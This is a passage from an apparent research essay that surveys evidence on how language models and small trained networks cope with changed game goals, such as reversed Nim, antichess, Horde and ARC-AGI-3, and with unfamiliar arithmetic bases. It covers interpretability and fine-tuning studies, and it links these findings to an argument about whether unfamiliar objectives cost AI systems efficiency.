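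Unlike a harness built for these games, the Provider Adapter adds no knowledge of them and only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness is itself an unfamiliar condition for them. The 37-point difference between 62.7% and 99.9% can therefore be seen as a sort of default-counterfactual gap, in which the game stays the same but the model loses its usual form of memory. The higher figure is the better guide to what an agent could do in practice.

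By November, several models had scored close to 100%. The list of scores in ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't identify the harness, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives separate figures for some models from the foundation's announcement of 4 December:

| Model | Date of listing | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 99.9 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.5 | 49.8 |
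| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.1 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 100.0 | 70.3 |

Two of the November scores, Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1%, must come from the Provider Adapter harness. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2's 81.2% is the highest score on the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists only these two harnesses for such models. The choice of harness also changes the ranking, since GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 on the Provider Adapter but well behind it on the standard harness.

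Not every recent model does well. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed on 5 November, scored 2.6%, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles with fixed pictures. As with the unfamiliar programming languages, models with fairly similar scores on one test can have very different scores on a less familiar one.

### How new the games were

The companies may have trained their models on similar games, which could explain scores this high. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour for each number in an ARC-AGI puzzle although the prompt hadn't said which colour each number stood for. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to memorise answers, but a company could still generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model to explore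 them.

There is some evidence that training of this kind helped Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

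Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular type, though the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two puzzles are very little evidence either way, but a model that states the rules before its first move has recognised the game rather than learned the rules by playing. Nobody has published a comparable test of GPT-6 Astra. Training on similar games is a much less plausible explanation for its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because the training data would have to include games similar to almost every private one.

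Thinking was also expensive, and the scores don't include that cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but running it on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A model can therefore take few actions and still use a lot of computation on each. These games have no familiar version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the cost comes from their unfamiliarity and how much from the model being expensive to run.

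ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a step change but doesn't claim that the model is generally intelligent. It points out that, unlike most real work, the games have a narrow format, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite end. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will be about creating new ideas.

Another limitation, which matters more for the orthogonality thesis, is that the games only had goals that people find natural in a game. The designers dropped any game whose goal fewer than two in ten people could discover and reach within about half an hour, which excluded any goal that no person would think of pursuing. GPT-6 Astra showed that it could identify new but natural goals without being told what they were, and pursue them more efficiently than most people.

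## Games in which the goal of play is changed

Keeping a game's rules but giving the player an unusual goal tests step 4, the move from changed rules to changed objectives, more directly. There is very little evidence of this kind. Most of the relevant studies either changed the goal without measuring how well models pursued it, or measured their play without comparing it with play under the ordinary goal.

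### How much skill survives a new goal

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several heaps, and normally whoever takes the last stone wins. To find the best move, a player writes each heap as a sum of different powers of two, so 3 is 2 + 1 and 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, and tries to leave a position in which each power appears an even number of times across all the heaps. Heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain four 1s, two 2s and two 4s, so the player who moves next loses against perfect play.

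If instead whoever takes the last stone loses, the same strategy still works while at least two heaps have more than one stone, but it changes after that. With heaps of 1, 1 and 3, the winning move under the usual goal is to remove the 3, because the opponent then has to take one of the two remaining stones and we take the other. Under the reversed goal, the winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. The opponent then takes one stone, we take one, and the opponent has to take the last.

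Heaps that start at 1, 3, 5 and 7 can pass through 384 combinations of sizes, and the winning moves differ between the two goals in 96 of them, or a quarter. Within one game, a player in a winning position has to change only one decision when the goal is reversed. But a player who forgets the reversal at that point loses to a perfect opponent, even if every earlier move was correct. A player could therefore get a high average score for move quality without ever winning.

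In chess, much less skill carries over. If the first player to lose all their pieces wins, the legal moves stay the same but losing material becomes an advantage, so the best move may be to offer the queen to a pawn. The version people play, called antichess, also makes captures compulsory and treats the king as an ordinary piece. Without compulsory captures, the opponent could refuse the queen. It is often hard to change only the goal and keep the game playable, which may be one reason few tests isolate that change.

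### Judging who won

To play for a new goal, a model first has to recognise when a player has achieved it. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested this by showing 14 models that take both images and text finished games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asking them to name the winner or the loser. Each board appeared once with the usual goal and once with the reverse, so that three in a row lost at tic-tac-toe and the player with fewer pieces won at Reversi. Because the boards were identical, this is the best-controlled comparison of goals so far, although the models didn't play the games.

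Alam also varied the words for the outcome. One version of the prompt used "KAP" and "POM" for the two players' results instead of winning and losing. Another used the same labels, with an explanation that KAP was the favourable outcome. The table gives the average percentage correct. Guessing would score 50%, since there are only two players.

| Words for the outcome | Usual goal, direct answer | Reversed goal, direct answer | Usual goal, chain of thought | Reversed goal, chain of thought |
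|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Neutral labels | 65.4 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Labels defined as favourable or not | 66.2 | 53.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

With neutral labels, the gap almost disappeared. The models could evidently use the reversed criterion to decide who was KAP, but they had trouble using it to decide who had done well. A gap of about 11 points remained when Alam replaced the images with boards drawn in text, so difficulty reading the images doesn't explain this.

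We can roughly estimate how often the models reverted to the usual goal. If a model reads the board correctly with probability *p* and reverts with probability *r*, its accuracy under the reversed goal is *p* − *r*(2*p* − 1), because a model that misreads the board and reverts gets the right answer by accident. If we take *p* from the scores for the usual goal, *r* is about 43% for direct answers and 16% with a chain of thought. The accuracy gap between the two goals narrowed only from 14.6 points to 10.9, so it understates how much the chain of thought helped.

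Most of the 14 models were small, and Alam limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. When answering directly, GPT-5.2, one of the strongest, scored 88.0% with the usual goal and 76.4% with the goal reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that did better with the reversed goal. The gap may be much smaller for models that reason at length, since DeepSeek-R1, given the plain prompt, made no mistakes in judging penalty shootouts where the lowest score won.

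*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) includes a harder kind of judgement. The model reads a description of a board game, including its board size and winning rule, and estimates how likely the first player is to win, or the game to end in a draw, if both sides play reasonably. The model needs some idea of how play would go, but it still doesn't have to choose a move.

### Following the rules under any goal

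In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, written in a formal logical language. The games include a version of checkers with new goals and "suicide" versions of four other games, which reverse the usual goal. The table shows the percentage of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that were exactly right, first with the ordinary goal and then with the changed one.

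| Game | Position after one move | List of legal moves | Position after five given moves | Five moves of its own and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 100 / 100 | 80 / 75 | 65 / 85 | 85 / 95 |
| Connect Four | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Dots and Boxes | 85 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 85 | 75 / 20 |
| Othello | 100 / 95 | 45 / 35 | 75 / 65 | 35 / 35 |
| Large tic-tac-toe | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 |

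The scores are almost the same for both goals, but they don't measure how well the model plays, and a model could get full marks while ignoring the goal. The first three tasks test whether the model can work out what a move does or which moves are legal, and the answers don't depend on how the game is won. In the fourth task, the model chose its own moves, but the prompt allowed random ones as long as they were legal.

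The one large difference, in Dots and Boxes, is therefore puzzling. If each score comes from 20 trials, as the figures suggest, the difference is too big to be chance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero on both versions, so the game seems to be difficult for reasons other than its goal.

The results suggest that an unusual goal in the rules didn't stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from predicting the effects of moves. Changing the wording had a larger effect. Across all 35 games, the model correctly predicted the position after five moves 73% of the time with the original names, but only 52 to 64% when Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders, unrelated words or random strings.

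In a trading game called *farmers*, the written rules make players lose their other goods whenever they buy or grow something, apparently because the designer forgot a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked. But when the models predicted positions, they assumed that players kept their goods, as common sense suggests. This is worrying for games with unusual goals, because a model might also mistake a strange goal for an error and silently correct it.

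### A chess network with a new goal

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested full games, though not with a general language model. They trained a network with 270 million weights on more than 500 million chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network takes in a position and outputs a move without searching ahead, so it can't be told in words that the goal has changed.

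They then tested the network on two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns and keeps the usual goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the ordinary pieces. White still tries to give checkmate, but Black has to capture everything White has. The network played people and programs on the website Lichess, and a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish. For Horde, they used a program derived from Stockfish and made for chess variants, because standard Stockfish can't play for Black's goal.

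| | Legal moves (%) | Lichess rating | Share of players it outranked (%) | Place in tournament of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9 | 1550 | 48.5 | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.4 | 1571 | 42.9 | 5th |
| Horde | 96.0 | 1178 | 8.4 | 6th |

The network nearly always followed the rules, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 could hardly tell whether openings were legal when the knights and bishops were swapped. The network's strategy adapted only in part. In Chess960, it was competitive with people on Lichess but fell behind Stockfish. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorised openings when the pieces start in different places, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any position. If so, comparing the network only with people would hide most of its loss of skill.

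In Horde, only Black has a new goal, while White has 36 pawns and the usual goal. The results table from Mészáros and colleagues implies that the network won 31 of 250 tournament games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. They report 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. They conclude that the network plays better with the new goal, but Black had an advantage in general, winning 61% of the games that the other programs played against each other. Black accounted for 59% of the network's wins, which is about what we'd expect from that advantage alone.

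Black's goal in Horde also favours capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess too. The network did capture pieces as Black, but it could have done so without adapting to the new goal. Losing chess would be a much better test, because the habit of capturing pieces would make the network lose.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) keeps the usual goal of chess, but it gives a reason to doubt that skill at chess puzzles reflects a general understanding that could serve a new goal. It tests how brittle chess-trained models are. A network with only 25 million weights, trained on puzzle positions and some games, found the best move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights that was trained on chess text, found it in 27.9%. But a version of the small network trained only on games played by computers found it in 2.2%,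 and most of its answers were not legal moves. That version had seen about 55,000 positions instead of 13 million, so the shortage of data may matter as much as the type of position.

Tang also paired a general language model with a chess program that checked its answers and returned feedback on errors, for up to ten attempts. The model's rate of best moves rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, and its rate of legal moves from 19.3% to 95.3%. Part of the goal in such a system is in the checking program, which resembles the separate reward function in Millidge's idealised agent. A developer could replace that program with one for losing chess without retraining the model, though Tang didn't try this.

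### Reversed Nim in disguise

The best evidence of skilled play for a reversed goal comes from *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026). Nine language models played Nim from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, under the rule that whoever takes the last stone loses. Each model played 100 games against a program that plays perfectly, going first in half of them. The first player always loses to perfect play from this position, so each model could win at most 50 games.

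GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 and three of the six smaller models each won 50 games. GPT-5 nano won the fewest, with 44. These scores are strong evidence that the models did not revert to the usual goal, because a model that did so at the one decision where the change matters would have lost every game.

Rada and Lisý also disguised the game in three ways without changing its structure or its reversed goal. In the first, players dim light bulbs, and whoever switches off the last one loses. In the second, they add stones to the heaps until each reaches a target size, and whoever completes the last heap loses. In the third, they help four characters escape across a grid. The three strongest models still chose a winning move at least 99% of the time when one was available and the choice mattered. Smaller models struggled most with the version with added stones, and GPT-OSS 120B's rate fell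 from 98% to 92%.

The disguises had more effect on how much the models reasoned. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 700 tokens per move in the plain game and about 1,340 when it had to add stones, though GPT-5.4's total rose by only 13%. The models usually recognized that they were playing Nim. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 did not mention Nim in about a quarter of their recorded reasoning on the version with added stones, but they still played almost perfectly.

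The same models had more trouble with some games that kept their usual goals. A player who plays well can always draw at tic-tac-toe, but against a perfect opponent GPT-5.4 lost 4 games out of 100 and GLM-5.2 lost 9. At Connect Four, the three strongest models lost all ten games to a moderately strong search program. Rada and Lisý point out that Nim has a compact formula for the best move, whereas the other games require judging threats on a board. That difference seems to have mattered more here than whether the goal was familiar.

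This experiment can't measure a default-counterfactual gap, because the models never played Nim with the usual goal. The reversed goal is also fairly familiar. Characters in the 1961 film *Last Year at Marienbad* play Nim from the same four heaps, and whoever takes the last piece loses. People have written a good deal about how to win this version.

In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had models play Nim and Fibonacci Nim with both the usual and reversed goals. In Fibonacci Nim, a player may take up to twice as many stones as the opponent just took. They averaged the win rates over the two goals, so the averages don't show the difference between them.

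Their study also found a way in which reversion could spread. They had copies of a model debate which move to make in Fibonacci Nim. If a model initially chose one move more than half the time, debate made that move even more common, whether it was right or wrong. Oh and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If a move's initial probability is *p*₀ and its current probability is *p*, another round of debate changes it to

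*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*p*₀

The first term is the chance that two copies agree on the move. The second is the chance that they disagree and then settle on that move, which depends on how popular the move was at the start. A move that begins with 60% support reaches about 74% after three rounds. So if a model's first answer usually suits the ordinary goal, asking copies of the model to check one another could make reversion to that goal more common.

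### An experiment that would isolate the goal

A clean test would change the objective but not the rules, and the new objective would be as hard as the old one. Matching the difficulty is the hardest part. In the earlier game, where players take one or two counters from a pile, the usual and reversed goals are about equally hard, because either way a player only needs to know the remainder when the number of counters is divided by three.

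Suppose the pile starts with an odd number of counters, and the player who ends up with an even number wins. Working backwards from the end of the game shows that the right move depends on the remainder when the number of counters left is divided by four, and on whether the player has taken an odd or even number so far. This gives eight cases instead of three. A model might therefore do worse with this goal because it has more cases to handle, not because the goal is unfamiliar.

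Ordinary tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both players play perfectly. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (2022) describes a version in which both players draw X's and whoever completes a row loses. The first player can always force a win in this version by starting in the centre, so a model's results in the two versions wouldn't be comparable without some adjustment.

*Word Subtraction Games* suggests a way to measure difficulty independently of familiarity. In these games, players take turns removing pieces from a string of letters. The paper proves that if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise the pieces that players may remove, then such a machine can also recognise the winning positions, even when the last player to move loses. An experimenter could choose games in which the smallest machine that recognises the winning positions is about the same size for each goal.

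The models would then play for the usual goal, a reversed goal and an arbitrary one, such as ending with an even number of counters. The arbitrary goal is important because people have written a lot about playing to lose, and models may have learned from it. The opponent should play perfectly, and the results should separate positions where the right move depends on the goal from those where it doesn't. In the first group, if a wrong move would have been right for the usual goal, the model has probably reverted to that goal. Other wrong moves are more likely to be slips.

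The earlier tests would make good comprehension checks. Before playing, a model could list the legal moves, as in the work of Świechowski and colleagues, and name the winners of finished games, as in Alam's. Half the prompts could call the objective "winning" and half could use a neutral label, to test whether wording also affects play.

The experiment should also count tokens, because step 5 is about efficiency. Rada and Lisý's software already runs games against a perfect opponent and records the tokens used per move, so the test would probably be easy to run. If a model played equally well for all three goals but needed twice as many tokens for the arbitrary one, the loss of efficiency from an unfamiliar goal would be a factor of 2, compared with 20 in the earlier invented example.

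## Training models on altered rules, and what they learn inside

Even a well-designed game test produces only scores, which don't show how a model got its answers. A model that gets every base-10 sum right may have a procedure for adding in any base, or one that works only in base 10. To tell these apart, researchers have trained networks on data they control and examined what happens inside networks as they calculate. Most of these networks are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

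### Numbers as positions on a dial

A language model turns each token it reads into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. The embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. The pattern that repeats every 10 steps works like a dial with one position for each last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position. To add 4, a network can turn the dial four places, with 0 following 9. Researchers disagree about how much models rely on this method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts evidence that models add by such rotations with evidence that they have separate groups of neurons for each decimal digit.

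The patterns alone prove little, because *Convergent Evolution* found them in every language model it examined and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, which can't add. A stricter test is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last decimal digit scored 85 on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It scored about 0 on an older type of network trained on the same text, although that network's repeating patterns were stronger.

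The last digit of a base-9 sum is the remainder after dividing by 9, so a model that adds in base 9 needs that remainder. Probes for it scored 10.5 on Llama-3-8B and 92.0 on DeepSeek-V3, which is over 80 times larger. Probes for the last decimal digit scored almost 100 on both models. Small models may therefore lack something useful for base 9 that large ones have.

To find out whether the periods come from base 10 itself, the same researchers trained networks from scratch on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes on the base-10 network read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and probes on the base-15 network did the same for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 network's patterns had arbitrary periods, and its probes did no better than chance.

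The researchers explain this by the factors of each base. In base 15, the last digit of 7 + 12 is 4, because 19 is one fifteen and four. A network can get this digit from two smaller sums. When divided by 3, 7 and 12 leave remainders of 1 and 0, which add to 1. When divided by 5, they leave 2 and 2, which add to 4. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 4. This works because 3 and 5 have no common factor. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, it has no such pair of factors. For example, 3 and 11 leave the same remainders when divided by 2 and by 8.

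This explanation may be incomplete, because odd plus odd is even in every base, and a dial with two positions would still supply part of the answer in base 16. The researchers also don't report how accurately the base-16 network added, so it may have done just as well by another method. But if the structure does help, it complicates the interpretation of Wu and colleagues' 2023 results. None of their altered bases (8, 9, 11 and 16) splits into two factors the way 10 does, so base 10 might have an advantage over all four that is unrelated to how common it is. That advantage couldn't explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, so familiarity remains the best explanation for that difference.

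### A familiar sum with a correction

Models trained on ordinary text seem to handle some altered sums by doing the familiar sum first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B reasons about hours, days and months. The model reuses its base-10 addition and then converts the result to fit a cycle of 24, 7 or 12, although a transformer can learn to do such sums in one step. To find the month six months after August, for instance, the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, which is February.

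In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced a similar correction. They gave models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. All six models could learn from the examples to answer 7, and the newer ones were almost always right after eight examples.

The researchers then examined the attention heads in one of the models, Gemma-2 9B. Attention heads are the components that move information between places in the text. In their account, the early layers compute the ordinary answer to 1 + 1. When the text gives 3 instead of 2, one group of heads detects the difference. At the final question, a second group retrieves that difference and changes the ordinary answer, 6, to 7, and a third group puts the result together.

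With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of these sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produce for ordinary sums. Gemma gave the ordinary answer every time, so its accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect. The same mechanism plays a part in base-8 addition, where the familiar answer also needs a correction because 5 + 6 is 13 instead of 11.

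This suggests that when a model reverts to the familiar task, it may have drafted the default answer and failed to correct it. That would fit the distilled model of Nguyen and colleagues, which worked out the base-7 digits correctly and then gave the base-10 sum. It also suggests that a model can do well on an altered task while its internal procedure is still built around the default. The correction is an extra step, which slightly supports step 5 of the argument, that unfamiliar objectives take more effort.

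A transformer's design doesn't force it to centre on base 10. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on all bases from 2 to 30 at once. Given a number, a base and a position, the network had to produce the digit in that position. It got 99.83% right on combinations of number and base that weren't in its training data. But every base had appeared in training with other numbers, and the numbers stopped at 999, so we don't know how it would do in base 31 or on larger numbers.

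### The mathematics of carrying

Bases can also differ in how hard they are to learn from nothing, and the differences come partly from carrying. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, study carrying with group theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with symmetry. In ordinary addition in base *b*, the digit we write in column *j* is

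*s*_j = *n*_j + *m*_j + *c*_j (mod *b*)

Here *n*_j and *m*_j are the two digits, *c*_j is the carry from the column to the right, and "mod *b*" means the remainder after dividing by *b*. The next carry is 1 if *n*_j + *m*_j + *c*_j is at least *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Other carry rules also work. A carry rule is a table of what to carry for each pair of digits, and it has to satisfy the grouping law, (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*). For two-digit numbers in base *b*, *b*^(*b* − 2) rules are equivalent to ordinary addition, which is 3 rules in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 100 million in base 10. Some of these rules break the grouping law for longer numbers. Under one base-4 rule, (001 + 002) + 003 is 322 but 001 + (002 + 003) is 022.

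The simplest alternatives always carry one fixed digit other than 1. If we always carry 2 in base 3, we count 00, 02, 01, 20, 22, 21 and so on. This is ordinary counting with the symbols 1 and 2 swapped, so in the terms used earlier it changes the wording and not the rule. Rules that carry different digits in different cases change more than the symbols.

Dawes and colleagues trained very small networks on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5, with a separate network for each carry rule. The networks received the digits column by column from the right, the order children use. Networks trained on rules with a single carried digit were nearly perfect on six-digit sums. Those trained on more irregular rules did much worse, and accuracy rose with how often a rule obeyed the grouping law (rank correlation 0.89). None of the networks had been trained on human text, so the differences came from the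 rules themselves, not from familiarity.

However, all ordinary bases use the same simple rule for carrying, and carries occur about equally often in each. Adding two random digits produces a carry with probability (*b* − 1)/(2*b*), which is 44.4% in base 9, 45% in base 10 and 46.9% in base 16. So this analysis gives no strong reason to expect addition to be harder in base 9 than in base 10.

### Easy and hard bases

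For other operations, the choice of base can matter a lot. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to compute one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves *n* if it is even and replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Each transformer read the digits of *n* in some base and wrote the digits of the result.

All the networks soon learned their training examples almost perfectly, but some took much longer to handle new numbers. A network trained on 2,000 numbers in base 8 got at most 49% of new numbers right within 30,000 training steps, while one trained on 64,000 got nearly all of them right. Two networks could therefore have the same near-perfect score on their training examples even though only one had learned the rule.

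The number of examples a network needed depended on how carries behave in the base. Suppose we are multiplying by 3 in base 6 and reach the digit 4. Adding the incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2 to 12 gives 12, 13 or 14, so we carry 2 in every case. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so we carry 1 or 2 depending on the incoming carry. A carry can then pass through a long run of digits, and the first digit of the answer may depend on the last digit of the number being multiplied. This can't happen in bases divisible by 3.

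Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that networks would need fewer examples in those bases, and then repeated the experiment with 5*n* + 1, which should favour bases divisible by 5. The table shows how many training integers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones, averaged over two runs.

| Base | 3*n* + 1 | 5*n* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,329 | – |
| 6 | 410 | 9,990 |
| 8 | 6,229 | 10,767 |
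| 10 | – | 466 |
| 12 | 1,701 | 7,907 |
| 16 | 5,464 | 7,559 |
| 20 | – | 1,993 |
| 24 | 2,025 | – |

Both predictions were right. Base 6 was the easiest base for the first operation and one of the hardest for the second, where it needed about 24 times as many examples. Carries don't explain all of the results, since base 6 also needed far fewer examples than bases 12 and 24. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that larger bases have more digit symbols, and so more combinations to learn.

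Every comparison between bases therefore mixes at least two things: how familiar the base is and how hard the operation is in that base. If a model multiplies by 5 better in base 10 than in base 9, the carries may be partly responsible, and base 9 should have the advantage when multiplying by 3. Addition is a fairer test. An incoming carry affects the outgoing one only if the two digits sum to *b* − 1, which has a 1/*b* chance of happening, or 11% in base 9 and 10% in base 10. Such a small difference can hardly explain GPT-4's 60-point gap.

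The method could also help repair step 1 of the argument, which assumes that two versions of a task are equally hard. An experimenter could train small networks from scratch on each version and count the examples they need to learn it. The count would measure difficulty without any influence from human text, at least for networks of that kind.

The study also shows that a successful probe doesn't prove that a network learned a feature in training. In base 8, a probe could perfectly read a number's remainder after division by 16 from a network with random weights, because the last two digits of the input determine that remainder. Only features that combine many digits, such as the first digit of the answer, were clearly easier to read from a trained network. This problem applies less to *Convergent Evolution*, where each number up to 999 was a single token and its last digit wasn't separately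 visible.

### Teaching a model base nine

If a gap comes from a lack of practice, training on the altered version should close it. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. They rewrote thousands of arithmetic and algebra problems and their worked solutions in base 9, and used 4,000 for training. The prompts never mentioned the base. One problem requires subtracting the sum of 3 and 6 from 153 − 140. In base 9, 3 + 6 is written as 10, so the answer is 13 − 10 = 3, whereas working in decimal gives 13 − 9 = 4.

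Before training, Qwen got 13% of these problems right and Ministral 12%, compared with 91% and 82% on ordinary versions. Those low scores don't measure skill at base 9, because nobody had told the models to use it.

The researchers compared two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In self-distillation, it learns to match the predictions of a teacher, which is a copy of the model that can see the worked solution. The practice text can come from the teacher or from the model's own attempts. For each method, the table shows the run that gained the most accuracy and that run's average change on five general tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following. All figures are in percentage points.

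| Training | Qwen, base 9 | Qwen, general tests | Ministral, base 9 | Ministral, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +59 | −7.9 | +58 | −5.5 |
| Self-distillation, teacher's text | +51 | −2.8 | +40 | −4.5 |
| Self-distillation, own attempts | +34 | −3.3 | +19 | −0.2 |

Supervised training brought both models to about 70%, still 12 to 20 points below their scores on ordinary problems, and made them worse at other tasks. Self-distillation taught them less but usually harmed their performance on other tasks less.

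Zuin and colleagues also trained the models on a task about positions on a grid, once with ordinary compass directions and once with every direction rotated by 90 degrees. The questions were identical in both versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one between bases. Supervised training raised Qwen's accuracy from 26% on the ordinary version and under 2% on the rotated one to about 98% on both.

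By contrast, when Qwen learned from its own attempts, it reached about 81% on the ordinary version but only about 36% on the rotated one. The researchers explain that a model's own answers stay close to what it already does, so it gets little practice at the new behaviour. Reinforcement learning also works from a model's own attempts and might have the same difficulty with a very unfamiliar rule, since it can't reward a correct answer the model never gives.

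Zuin and colleagues say their test measures transfer to new problems of the same kind, not a general change in how the models do arithmetic. They didn't test whether the models had improved at base 8 or could still add in base 10. Since the prompts didn't indicate which base to use, a trained model would presumably answer many ordinary sums in base 9 too. Training may have replaced one default base with another without making the model better at switching between them.

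That matters less for a model that acquires an unusual goal through training than for one that has to pursue a new goal on request, because the training would also give the model practice at the goal.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on altered stories

How a model practises may affect how well its skill survives later changes. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on theory-of-mind questions. One version of the model learned by supervised training to give the answer directly. Another learned by reinforcement learning to reason in writing first, with a reward for a correct answer. The researchers then made small edits that reversed the right answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike". These are the percentages correct on two sets of questions:

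| Training | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, edited | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 46.0 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

After supervised training, accuracy was 17.1 and 14.1 points lower on the edited stories than on the originals, compared with only 7.9 and 4.7 points lower after reinforcement learning. Supervised training still improved the model's accuracy on the edited stories. Before training, the model scored almost the same on both versions, but on OpenToM this was only because it did badly on both.

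We can't credit reinforcement learning alone for the smaller drops, because that model also wrote out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues trained a third version by reinforcement learning without reasoning, and on the original OpenToM questions it did worse than the supervised one (78.7%), but they give no scores for it on the edited stories. The small models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* still had large drops after reinforcement learning.

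The skill learned through reinforcement learning also transferred further than the skill learned through supervised training. After training only on OpenToM, the model that reasoned rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, while the supervised model fell to 56.8%. When the models were trained only on OpenToM questions about what one person thinks, then tested on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, the model that reasoned scored 74.3% and the supervised model scored 65.3%.

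These benefits depended on the training data. Some popular sets of theory-of-mind questions have shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answer without any reasoning about minds. With every method, the model trained on one such set reached 94 to 96% on new questions from that set, but its accuracy on a different set fell from 43.6% to about 35%. So reinforcement learning doesn't prevent a model from learning a narrow shortcut if the shortcut earns the reward.

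Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found signs of such narrowness inside small models that had learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. As the largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got better at the game, its internal states came to reflect mainly whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, both of which it could read directly from the prompt. They still represented threats, forks and the symmetry of the board only weakly. The model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words.

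A general method for tic-tac-toe should treat a board and its mirror image alike. The trained model chose corresponding moves on such pairs only 57% of the time, and it did no better on boards it had practised on than on boards it had never seen.
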